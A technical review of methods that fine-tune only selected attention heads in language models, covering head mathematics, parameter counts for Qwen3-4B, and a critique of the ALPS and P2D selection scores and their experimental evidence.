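# Training only selected attention heads: cost, transfer across datasets and forgetting

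## Attention heads and the idea of training only a few of them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text. Many then fine-tune it, which means training it further on something narrower, such as mathematics problems or programming. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in the network. A variant that uses fewer computing resources changes only some of the attention heads, which are small parallel units that carry information from one position in the text to another. Models with one to fourteen billion parameters commonly have between 500 and 2,000 heads, so anyone who wants to train only a few needs a way to choose them.

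### What a head computes

Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Every token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers. Each block computes an adjustment, which the network adds to the vector before passing the vector on.

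Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors. Head $h$ multiplies $X$ by three matrices of its own, which gives every token a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than the original vector:

$$Q^h = XW_Q^h, \qquad K^h = XW_K^h, \qquad V^h = XW_V^h$$

The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for that pair. The head divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and a function named softmax turns each token's row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output for a token is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

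$$O^h = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^h (K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V^h$$

Suppose a token's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the output comes from the value of the first token. In models that generate text, a mask removes the scores for later positions, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

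A fourth matrix, the output matrix, converts the result back to the full width of the token vector. Vaswani and colleagues join the outputs of all heads end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) cuts that matrix into a slice $W_O^h$ for each head and writes the same result as a sum, $\sum_h O^h W_O^h$. The head is a natural unit for selective training because each head contributes one term to this sum, and a researcher can delete or retrain that term without changing the weights behind the others.

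Heads cannot be trained fully separately in models that use grouped-query attention, a common design in which each head keeps its own query matrix but a group of heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *GQA* because generating text requires the hardware to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, which slows the model down. In their tests on a large translation and summarisation model, eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. With 32 heads and eight groups, heads 1 to 4 share the first pair of key and value matrices, heads 5 to 8 share the second, and so on. Training the key and value weights used by one head therefore also changes what the other three heads in its group compute, even when their query weights stay fixed.

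Grouped-query attention remains common. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a model family with 32 query heads and eight key and value heads per layer. Some other recent models use different designs. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), OLMo3 has equal numbers of query, key and value heads, and Qwen3.5 uses ordinary attention in only one layer out of four and Gated DeltaNet, a different mechanism, in the rest. The small Qwen3.5 model has eight layers with ordinary attention, each with 16 query heads, for a total of 128, according to its developer, Qwen. Its predecessor, Qwen3-4B, has 1,152, so methods that select ordinary attention heads have far fewer to choose from in the newer model.

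The feed-forward blocks, or multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, sit between the attention blocks and hold most of the weights. An MLP layer works on each position separately, expanding the token vector to a greater width, applying a nonlinear function and projecting the result back. Only attention moves information between positions.

### How much of a model the heads hold

Qwen3-4B is a convenient example because its dimensions are public and several of the experiments on head selection use it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers, each with 32 query heads and eight key-value heads. Qwen's configuration file specifies a token vector of 2,560 numbers, a head size of 128 and an MLP width of 9,728.

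| Part of Qwen3-4B | Weights in one layer | Weights in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query matrices | 2,560 × 4,096 = 10.5 million | 0.377 billion | 9.4% |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 2,560 × 1,024 = 5.2 million | 0.189 billion | 4.7% |
| Output matrices | 4,096 × 2,560 = 10.5 million | 0.377 billion | 9.4% |
| MLP layers | 3 × 2,560 × 9,728 = 74.7 million | 2.690 billion | 66.9% |
| Token embeddings | none | 0.389 billion | 9.7% |

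The token embeddings are the table that assigns each token its starting vector. Attention accounts for 0.944 billion of the 4.022 billion weights, the same totals that Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Together, the attention and MLP rows match the 3,633,511,936 non-embedding parameters reported in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025), except for a few hundred thousand normalisation weights.

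A tenth of the attention weights is thus 94 million, or about 2.3% of the model. Training the chosen heads would update this many weights if they fill whole groups. If 115 chosen heads were each in a different group, and the complete key and value pair for each were trained too, the total would be 151 million weights, or 3.7%. A method that does not train the output matrices would train 1.4% of the model if its heads fill whole groups. All these figures assume that the MLP layers stay fixed, but a method described as training "10% of attention parameters" might also train those layers.

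### Fine-tuning, freezing and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions $x$ with correct answers $y$. Training lowers a loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answers, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights by a small amount to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of examples.

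Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning needs prompts and a way to score answers, but no example answers to imitate. The language model generates several answers to each prompt, a scoring program rewards the good ones, and the update makes rewarded answers more probable. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, each step used 16 prompts with four generated answers each, and a verifier specific to the task (mathematics, coding or following instructions) scored the answers.

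A frozen weight is still used in every computation, but fine-tuning doesn't change it. Freezing weights mainly saves memory. Shi and colleagues put the gradients for Qwen3-4B, stored at four bytes per weight, at 15.0 GiB when all weights are trained and 3.5 GiB when only the attention weights are. Training a tenth of the attention weights would need about 0.35 GiB for gradients. Adam, the usual optimiser, also stores two running averages for every weight it updates. At the same precision, these would take about 30 GiB when all weights are trained and 0.7 GiB when only a tenth of the attention weights are.

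Training only a few heads saves less computation than memory, because the model must still run in full on every example and gradients must pass back through frozen layers to reach any trainable head below them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the best-known method for training a small number of parameters, reduced the trainable parameters of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by up to 10,000 times. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, but throughput rose only from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor.

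LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. For the query matrix of one Qwen3-4B layer, a rank of 16 means training about 106,000 numbers instead of 10.5 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training gives a finished model that runs no slower than the original. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and froze the MLP layers. Later papers, such as *BaLoRA* (2026), describe applying the method to every linear layer.

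LoRA is the obvious alternative to head selection, but it restricts training differently. It typically changes every head in a layer through low-rank updates, and the heads in a matrix share the same $A$. Head selection lets the chosen heads change in any way and keeps the weights of the other heads fixed. Experiments are needed to determine which restriction reduces performance less.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

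Much of this literature describes its subject as efficient alignment, a term that can mislead. *ALPS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "task alignment" to mean adding the knowledge that a particular task requires, and gives examples of specialised models for mathematics, code, medical diagnosis and protein structure. In AI safety, alignment means making a model behave as people intend, which includes refusing to help with serious harm, telling the truth and not flattering the user. *ALPS* lists work on model safety separately, as one of several other uses of attention heads. Raising a model's mathematics score does not in itself make the model safer or more honest. Below, "alignment" has the task sense unless the text mentions safety or honesty.

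### Importance as the damage done by removal

The most direct test of whether a head matters to a task is to take it out. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set a head's output to zero and measure the loss of accuracy:

$$\Delta_h = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

The first term is the accuracy of the complete model $M$ on task $T$, and the second is its accuracy without head $h$. Chen and colleagues use the same difference to define which heads are important for a task, but their method ranks heads by a substitute that takes less computation.

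When Bair and colleagues removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by 41 percentage points on average, while its average score on four general benchmarks fell by one point. Two heads accounted for 35 points of the GSM8K drop. In Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K accuracy fell by 60 points.

Finding those heads by brute force is slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing them one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations. With the 100 GSM8K questions that Bair and colleagues used for the search, that means generating over 100,000 answers. Removing one head at a time can also miss heads that back each other up, because losing either one does little harm while the other remains. A greedy search partly solves this problem by removing the most damaging head, testing all the others again, and continuing until it has five. This takes 5,120 evaluations,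 while testing every possible set of five would take about nine trillion. The search has to be repeated for each new model or task.

Bair and colleagues shortened the search by switching off random subsets of heads and using a regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the drop in performance. This took 100 to 200 evaluations. On GSM8K, switching off the five heads found with 100 evaluations lowered the score by 48 points, compared with 55 for the greedy search. Other methods score heads by their weights, activations or gradients, without removing any.

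Even an exact measurement of the damage from removing a head would not by itself show that the head is task-specific, because some heads are necessary for almost everything. Removing a single head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in coding and 38 on the general benchmarks, and the model began repeating itself. Bair and colleagues filter out such "universal" heads before they label any head task-specific. They also found that the task-specific heads are not enough by themselves, since a model that kept them but lost most of the others performed poorly.

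Removing heads identifies those that a present ability depends on, but these may not be the heads where training would improve the model most. A head can be indispensable to arithmetic and already work so well that changing it would bring little gain. Bair and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on model editing, where changing the weights that appear to hold a piece of information is not always the best way to alter what the model does. High removal damage is a reason to try training a head, but only a training run can show whether it was a good choice.

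### Three claims and the evidence that bears on them

Chen and colleagues make all three of the main claims for training only selected heads. First, they claim that it matches or beats ordinary fine-tuning while updating far fewer weights. Second, they claim that heads chosen on one dataset also work for another of the same kind, so developers could select heads once and reuse the selection. Third, they claim that the model keeps more of its earlier abilities because most of its heads have not changed. They describe their evidence for the second and third claims as preliminary.

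The most direct evidence on cost comes from experiments in which researchers train copies of one model on the same data, changing only which weights they update, and compare the scores. Full fine-tuning and LoRA are natural baselines, but the essential control is to train an equal number of randomly chosen heads. If random heads do as well as selected ones, the benefit comes from training fewer weights, and ranking the heads is wasted effort. To test transfer, researchers choose heads on one dataset and train them on another. This test needs the random control just as much.

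Measuring how well rankings agree takes less compute, since it requires no fine-tuning on the second dataset. Shi and colleagues, for instance, rank the heads separately on non-overlapping samples of a thousand problems and compute how closely the orderings match. Close agreement means that a small sample is enough to produce the ranking. It is weaker evidence for transfer, because even a perfectly stable ranking can be a poor guide to which heads are worth training.

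Retention tests compare a model's scores on unrelated benchmarks, or on a task it learned earlier, before and after the new training. A model that has hardly changed will have forgotten little, so a good retention score is evidence for a method only if the model also learned the new task.

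## Choosing heads by how much their weights change

Finding important heads by removing them takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the model. ALPS (Attention Localization and Pruning Strategy), a method by Chen and colleagues, scores heads without running the model. It compares the weights of a base model with those of a copy already fine-tuned on the task, and picks the heads that differ most. Chen and colleagues then train only those heads in the base model. "Pruning" here means freezing the other heads, which stay in the model. For the conference version of July 2025, they replaced "alignment" in the title with "adaptation", which describes the method more accurately.

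ALPS is based on the assumption that the heads most worth training are those that fine-tuning changes most. This is plausible, but the score is calculated from the weights in several steps, and each step affects which heads rank highest.

### From two models to a list of heads

The method starts from a base model and a task-tuned model with the same architecture. For each head in each model, it multiplies the query, key and value matrices together:

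$$M^h = W_Q^h\,(W_K^h)^\top\,W_V^h$$

It then applies a single softmax to all the entries of $M^h$:

$$P^h = \operatorname{softmax}(M^h/\tau)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences between entries. Chen and colleagues set it to 1. The parameter alignment distribution (PAD) score of a head is the Wasserstein-1 distance between its distribution in the base model and its distribution in the task-tuned model:

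$$s_h = W_1\!\left(P^h_{\text{base}},\,P^h_{\text{tuned}}\right)$$

This distance is also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is pictured as a row of piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

By default, ALPS selects the 10% of heads with the highest scores, which is 103 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. It then restarts training from the base model. At every step, it sets the gradient to zero for the query, key and value weights of all other heads, so the optimiser does not change them. This mask covers only attention weights. When Chen and colleagues froze every head as a control, training still changed the model's scores, so other parts of the network must have changed.

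### A worked example

Suppose a token vector has three numbers and the head size is one, so each of a head's three matrices is a single column. Heads A and B both start with query weights (2, 1, 0), key weights (1, 0, 1) and value weights (0.5, 1, 0.5). The dot product of the key and value columns is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, and multiplying the query column by 1 gives (2, 1, 0). Softmax turns this into (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

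Fine-tuning now changes only the query weights, to (1, 2, 0) in head A and (2, 1.5, 0) in head B. Two ways of calculating the Wasserstein distance give different answers about which head changed more.

| Head | Product after tuning | Softmax after tuning | Distance by position | Distance by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 0) | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 0.420 | 0 |
| B | (2, 1.5, 0) | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.069 |

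The calculation by position treats the entries as amounts of probability at places 1, 2 and 3. In head A, 0.42 of the probability moves one place. In head B, 0.091 moves from the first place to the second and 0.012 from the third to the second. The calculation by value ignores the places, sorts each list and averages the differences between numbers of equal rank. Head A's list contains the same three numbers before and after tuning, so its distance is zero, even though its query weights changed more than head B's. If only one head can be trained, the first calculation selects A and the second selects B.

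The formula for the PAD score fits either calculation. In the README of their released code, Chen and colleagues list SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, among the requirements and a "normalized" Wasserstein distance as the default, but they don't define this distance. SciPy's *wasserstein_distance* function compares matrix entries by value if the program passes them as samples, and by position if it passes them as weights on a list of positions.

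Both versions have drawbacks. The distance by position depends on how the positions in a token vector are numbered, which is arbitrary. Swapping the second and third components everywhere in the network would not change the model's behavior, but it would double head A's distance by position to 0.84. The distance by value depends only on the overall spread of the entries. If fine-tuning added random amounts 1% as large as the entries and unrelated to their old values, the spread would widen by only about 0.005%, so a head could change in many places at once and still get a low score.

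### What the product measures

No head actually computes $M^h$. Leaving out the softmax and the scaling, a head's output is

$$O^h = X\,W_Q^h\,(W_K^h)^\top\,X^\top X\,W_V^h$$

The token vectors $X$ appear between the key and value matrices. They drop out, leaving $X M^h$ up to a constant, only if their components are uncorrelated and equally large, which is not true of real models. Llama and Qwen models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so $W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top$ gives the exact attention score only for a token's attention to itself. The later work that reuses the head-selection score aptly calls the product a "composite proxy matrix".

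Chen and colleagues also give the wrong dimensions for $M^h$ in the ALPS paper. They describe it as a square matrix with one row and one column for each number in the token vector. In Llama-3.1-8B the token vector has 4,096 numbers and each head has size 128, so $W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top$ is 4,096 by 4,096, but multiplying it by the value matrix gives a 4,096 by 128 matrix. Multiplying that by the head's slice of the output matrix would make it square again.

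The PAD score leaves out the output matrix, so a head would score zero if fine-tuning changed only its output weights. ALPS does not train the output weights of the selected heads either, so the score covers the same weights as the later training.

Another problem is that the product magnifies some changes more than others. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta$ to the query matrix, the product changes by $\Delta (W_K^h)^\top W_V^h$. If one head's key and value weights are twice as large as another's, its product changes four times as much for the same $\Delta$. This could strongly affect the ranking, because the AdamW optimiser used for ALPS rescales gradients so that all weights tend to move by similar amounts. Heads with large weights in the base model could then score highly on any task. Ranking heads by the size of their original weights, with no task-tuned model, would be a simple test of this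 explanation, but neither ALPS nor its successor includes it.

### A softmax over half a million entries

The product has 524,288 entries per head in Llama-3.1-8B, so the average probability after the softmax is about 0.0000019. The entries themselves are small. If the weights were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, a reasonable order of magnitude for a language model, the entries of the product would have a standard deviation of about 0.006. For entries that small, the softmax is almost a straight line:

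$$p_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + m_i - \bar m\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is an entry of the product, $\bar m$ is the average entry, and $N$ is the number of entries. Most of the probabilities would then be within 1% of the average.

The scores can still rank heads when the distribution is nearly uniform. The change in each probability is the change in the corresponding entry minus the average change, all divided by $N$. Since $N$ is the same for every head in a model, dividing by it makes all the scores tiny without changing their order. Numbers in 32-bit precision are accurate enough to preserve these small differences, but bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for storing language models, can be off by up to 0.4%. Rounding the probabilities to bfloat16 would erase most of the differences that fine-tuning makes.

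Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Data*, use the same score with a temperature of 0.1. Their method, P2D, selects heads, uses them to select training examples, and then trains those heads on those examples. They warn that temperatures above 1 make the distributions so uniform that the choice of heads becomes close to random. On the estimate above, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would raise the typical deviation from the average from 0.6% to 6%, where the softmax is still roughly linear. The temperature should therefore hardly affect the ranking, unless the real entries are much larger than estimated or rounding has already damaged the scores.

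### Linear and quadratic distances

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason for preferring the Wasserstein distance to the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions through the logarithm of their ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i P_{\text{base}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{base}}(i)}{P_{\text{tuned}}(i)}$$

They model fine-tuning as a small shift $\Delta$ that slides the whole distribution along without changing its shape. In that case

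$$W_1 \approx \lVert\Delta\rVert, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,I\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to a shift. Because the KL divergence depends on the square, they argue, it gives too little weight to small but significant changes.

This argument can't justify a different choice of heads, because ALPS uses only the order of the scores, and squaring positive numbers preserves their order. For example, shifts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09.

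The factor $I$ could change the order if it differs between heads. Suppose one head shifts by 0.2 and has $I = 1$, while another shifts by 0.15 and has $I = 4$. The Wasserstein distance ranks the first head higher, but the KL divergences are 0.02 and 0.045, which ranks the second higher. The ALPS argument would need evidence that $I$ varies in this way and that the Wasserstein order is better. For nearly uniform distributions, $I$ does not vary, because the KL divergence is about half the variance of the changes in a head's entries for every head.

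Modelling fine-tuning as a shift of the whole distribution does not fit the method either. Adding the same number to every entry of $M^h$ leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the PAD score would be zero. If the distance compares values, the model still does not fit, because both lists of probabilities average $1/N$ and so one cannot be a shifted copy of the other. For the small random changes described earlier, the distance by value grows with the square of the change, which is the behaviour Chen and colleagues criticise in the KL divergence.

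They also object that the KL divergence can become infinite when the task-tuned distribution has probabilities near zero. This should not happen here, because a softmax over such small entries produces no probabilities near zero relative to the average.

### How the measures compare in training

The experiments are better evidence than the theory. Chen and colleagues used each of four measures to select 10% of heads, trained those heads, and averaged the results over eight benchmarks of general ability, mathematics and coding. They tested randomly selected heads separately, which serves as the control.

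| Heads selected by | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 19.15 | 29.92 | 43.81 |
| Euclidean distance | 27.61 | 38.51 | 50.32 |
| KL divergence | 29.03 | 39.63 | 51.60 |
| Wasserstein-1 (PAD score) | 29.29 | 40.70 | 52.41 |
| Random selection | 27.25 | 39.73 | 50.44 |

The PAD score was the only measure that beat random selection on all three models. Heads with the largest Euclidean change did slightly worse than random ones on the two larger models, which is some evidence against the idea that heads are worth training just because their weights changed a lot.

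Selecting heads by PAD score gives results 0.3 to 1.1 points higher than selecting them by KL divergence. The table gives one score per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to know how much of that difference is due to chance. For nearly uniform distributions, the Euclidean distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the changes in a head's entries, and the KL divergence to their variance, so the two should select almost the same heads, but their results differ by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Either the entries are much larger than estimated above, or scores can vary by more than a point for reasons unrelated to which heads the method selects. The KL divergence did better than the Euclidean distance on all three models, which is some evidence against pure chance.

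Cosine similarity gave the strangest result. On the 8B model, training the heads chosen by cosine similarity gave a score of 43.81, compared with 50.44 for random heads and 49.82 when Chen and colleagues trained no heads. They suggest that cosine similarity reflects the overall resemblance of two matrices and misses important local changes. But a measure that is merely uninformative should do about as well as random selection, so a score this far below random needs another explanation.

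The bad result may have come from ranking the heads backwards. ALPS keeps the heads with the highest scores, and the heads that changed least have the highest cosine similarity. If ALPS did keep those heads, the result would support the method, because it would mean that training the least-changed heads does harm. The README describes the cosine option as a distance, which would put the most-changed heads first, but the experiments may have used different code. Rounding could also have caused the bad result. The cosine similarity of two nearly uniform lists is so close to 1 that many heads could tie, and a sorting program might then take the first heads in the list, all from the same few layers.

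P2D shows the same pattern. Training heads selected by cosine similarity gave a score of 63.28 on GSM8K, while training random heads on the same selected data gave 67.13. Chen and colleagues also compared the Wasserstein score with a gradient-based score, which ranks heads by how strongly the training loss responds to them. Results on DialogSum (dialogues to summarise) and BioInstruct (biomedical questions) measure word overlap with a reference answer.

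| Qwen-2.5 model | Score used | GSM8K | DialogSum | BioInstruct | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Cosine similarity | 63.28 | 28.37 | 21.43 | 10 seconds |
| 7B | Gradient-based | 76.48 | 43.79 | 33.08 | 10 minutes |
| 7B | Wasserstein-1 | 78.82 | 44.04 | 32.74 | 30 seconds |
| 14B | Gradient-based | 86.55 | 48.21 | 36.92 | 23 minutes |
| 14B | Wasserstein-1 | 87.62 | 49.38 | 37.84 | 70 seconds |
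| 32B | Gradient-based | 88.65 | 51.34 | 44.23 | 30 minutes |
| 32B | Wasserstein-1 | 89.34 | 53.45 | 46.23 | 100 seconds |

The Wasserstein row in the comparison is labelled Qwen-2.5-7B, but its figures are averages over three models. In the main results of the same paper, P2D scores 82.56 on GSM8K with Qwen-2.5-7B, 84.78 with Qwen-3-8B and 69.12 with Llama-3-8B, which average to the 78.82 in that row. The row's DialogSum and BioInstruct figures are three-model averages too. If the gradient-based row is also an average, the comparison is fair and only the label is wrong. If it comes from Qwen-2.5-7B alone, the Wasserstein score's lead on GSM8K is 6.1 points, not 2.3. The cosine result of 63.28 could also be either an average or a Qwen-2.5-7B score, but it is below random selection either way, since random heads scored 72.89 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

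The advantage of the Wasserstein score grows with model size on DialogSum and BioInstruct, but on GSM8K it shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.1 and then 0.7. The GSM8K result contradicts Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage grows with model size on all benchmarks.

The difference in scoring time may partly reflect how much data each method used. The Wasserstein score requires a task-tuned model, which the gradient-based score does not, and even P2D's brief version of that training takes about 1% as long as full fine-tuning. On the 7B model, the gradient-based score's time rises from 10 minutes to 1.9 hours when the data is UltraChat, a large collection of general conversations, which suggests that the program processed a large share of each dataset. P2D's task-tuned model was trained on only 100 examples. Calculating the gradient-based score on 100 examples would be much faster and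 would make the comparison more informative.

### Where the task-tuned model comes from

ALPS chooses heads using only weights, but its choice still depends indirectly on task data. The task-tuned model got its weights from training on that data, and different data would have changed them differently. Chen and colleagues present ALPS as a way to avoid data dependence because, unlike methods based on activations, it doesn't run task examples through the model to choose heads.

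In the main ALPS experiments, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole base model on the task and used the result to select heads. They then trained only those heads on the same dataset, starting again from the base model's weights. Anyone who follows this procedure already has a fully fine-tuned model before ALPS begins. The training times reported for ALPS are shorter than those for full fine-tuning, so they cannot include this first run.

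Measuring the changes in a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned takes less compute. Chen and colleagues mention CodeLlama, a coding model derived from Llama 2, and Qwen-2.5-Coder. This works only for popular tasks, and the two models being compared must have the same architecture and size. They must also be closely related, or their differences will reflect more than the task. The example in the README compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Both descend from Qwen2.5-7B but went through separate instruction training, so their differences reflect that training as well as learning to code.

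Chen and colleagues tested a ready-made model and two kinds of fine-tuning that need fewer resources on the smaller Llama models. The table shows their average results over the six mathematics and coding benchmarks, with random selection included for comparison.

| Source of the task-tuned model | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on all the data | 28.6 | 42.7 |
| Ready-made model | 27.6 | 42.9 |
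| Fine-tuning on 10% of the data | 28.2 | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuning 10% of parameters, attention only | 28.7 | 41.8 |
| None (random heads) | 26.5 | 42.5 |

On the 1B model, every source gave better results than random selection, and those that took less compute came close to full fine-tuning. On the 3B model, no source was better than random by more than 0.4 points, and the two kinds of fine-tuning that took less compute were worse than random. Chen and colleagues conclude that ALPS does not need a full fine-tuning run. The 3B results suggest another explanation, that the source makes little difference because selecting heads adds little on these benchmarks.

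Of these methods, P2D does the least training to choose heads. Its first stage, Fast Head Identification, fine-tunes all the weights for 20 steps on 100 randomly chosen examples, using all 100 at every step. The resulting proxy model is used only to rank the heads. On three models and three tasks, heads selected with the proxy gave final scores within one point of those selected with a fully fine-tuned model. With only 50 examples and 10 steps, the average GSM8K score was 75.20, compared with 78.82 for the standard setting. Increasing the steps from 20 to 50 made almost no difference in one comparison, but elsewhere in the paper it raised GSM8K to 79.37 and lowered DialogSum from 44.04 to 42.18. Chen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

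The proxy is a bad model. The three base models average 58.9 on GSM8K, but the proxy scores 18.45, and it is also worse than the base models on DialogSum and BioInstruct. After 50 steps it reaches 52.78 on GSM8K, still below the base models' average. The weight changes that determine the ranking therefore come from a stage when training has mostly disrupted the model. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking of heads settles before accuracy improves. The final scores are well above those for random heads, so the ranking has some value, but it may not reflect the task. If the score mainly picks out heads with large weights in the base model, a brief and disruptive training run would find them just as well. Training a proxy for 20 steps on unrelated text would help show whether the ranking depends on the task or on the base model's weights.

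### Heads that share keys and values

All the Llama and Qwen models in these experiments use grouped-query attention. ALPS assigns each head $h$ to the shared key and value pair with the number $\lceil hg/n \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of heads in a layer, $g$ is the number of pairs and the brackets mean rounding up. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 heads and eight pairs, head 20 uses pair 5, which heads 17, 18 and 19 use as well. (Chen and colleagues write that each pair serves eight heads, but eight is the number of pairs.)

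This makes the gradient mask contradictory. If head 20 is selected and heads 17 to 19 are not, the rule requires the program to train pair 5 for head 20 and freeze it for the others. In practice the selection follows the query heads, so the program trains the pair.

The effect on a frozen head can be large. Suppose head 17 scores three tokens 2, 1 and 0, which gives the first token 67% of the head's attention. If training head 20 changes the key matrix they share and raises the first token's score in head 17 to 3, that token's share rises to 84%. Chen and colleagues state that the mask lets unselected heads keep their pre-trained knowledge "without interference". When heads share keys and values, this is true only in groups with no selected heads.

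The number of heads affected depends on how the selected heads are distributed across groups. If the 103 selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B fill whole groups, almost no frozen head changes. If they are chosen at random, they fall into about 89 of the model's 256 groups, and training alters roughly 250 heads that are supposed to be frozen. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which P2D uses, seven heads share each pair, so training 79 of its 784 heads chosen at random would affect about half of the model's heads.

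Sharing also complicates the comparison with random heads. Heads in the same group share two of the three matrices in the PAD product, so a large change in the shared weights tends to raise all their scores together. Heads selected by PAD score are therefore likely to cluster in fewer groups than random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 103 heads that fill whole groups have about 81 million query, key and value weights in total, while 103 random heads have about 147 million. So two experiments that both train "10% of heads" can differ almost twofold in the number of attention weights they train, and can also differ in how many frozen heads they affect. Selecting whole groups in both experiments would remove this difference. Training only the query weights of the selected heads would also remove it and would keep the other heads' weights fixed, but the selected heads would have less room to change.

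## Choosing heads by activations, learned scales and gradients

ALPS ranks heads by comparing weights, which requires a model already trained on the task. The other selection methods run task examples through the base model and rank heads by their outputs (activations), by the size of a small adjustment learned for each head, or by the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights.

### Linear probes on head outputs

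A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used probes to find heads whose outputs distinguish true statements from false ones. The data came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Pairing each question with several true and false answers gave 5,918 labelled examples.

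They ran every example through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of each of its 1,024 heads at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe on four fifths of the examples to predict whether the answer was true, then ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy on the remaining fifth. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many were no better than guessing. A single probe that used the outputs of all the heads reached only 84.4%.

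Li and colleagues added a fixed vector to the output of each top-ranked head while the model generated an answer, rather than training the heads. Each vector points from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones. On a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, the unmodified model got 30.5. Adding the vectors to every head raised this to 35.4, and adding them only to the top-ranked heads raised it to 42.3. The comparison did not include randomly chosen heads.

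### HiFi and information richness

In *HiFi*, Gui and Xiao (2023) selected heads using a score that needs no labels, then trained the weights of those heads. They used BERT-large, an older language model with 24 layers of 16 heads each.

For one input, a head's output is a matrix with a row for each token. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate patterns, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the strength of each pattern. The "information richness" of a head is the number of patterns needed to reach 90% of the total strength:

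$$I_h = \min\left\{t : \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_t}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \ge 0.9\right\}$$

A head with singular values 6, 2, 1 and 1 scores 3, because the first three add up to nine tenths of the total. A head with values 9.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 1. Averaging over about 300 inputs gave stable results. Since the score doesn't use labels, two tasks with different questions about the same texts would get the same heads.

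HiFi also measures how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads in a layer vary together. It then uses PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by their links, to combine the two measures. Information richness sets each head's starting probability, and the correlations determine how probability moves between heads. Gui and Xiao then fine-tuned the query, key and value weights of the three highest-ranked heads in each layer, which make up 4.2% of the model.

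With a damping factor below 1, PageRank converges to the same scores from any starting probabilities, so information richness can affect this ranking only if the algorithm stops early.

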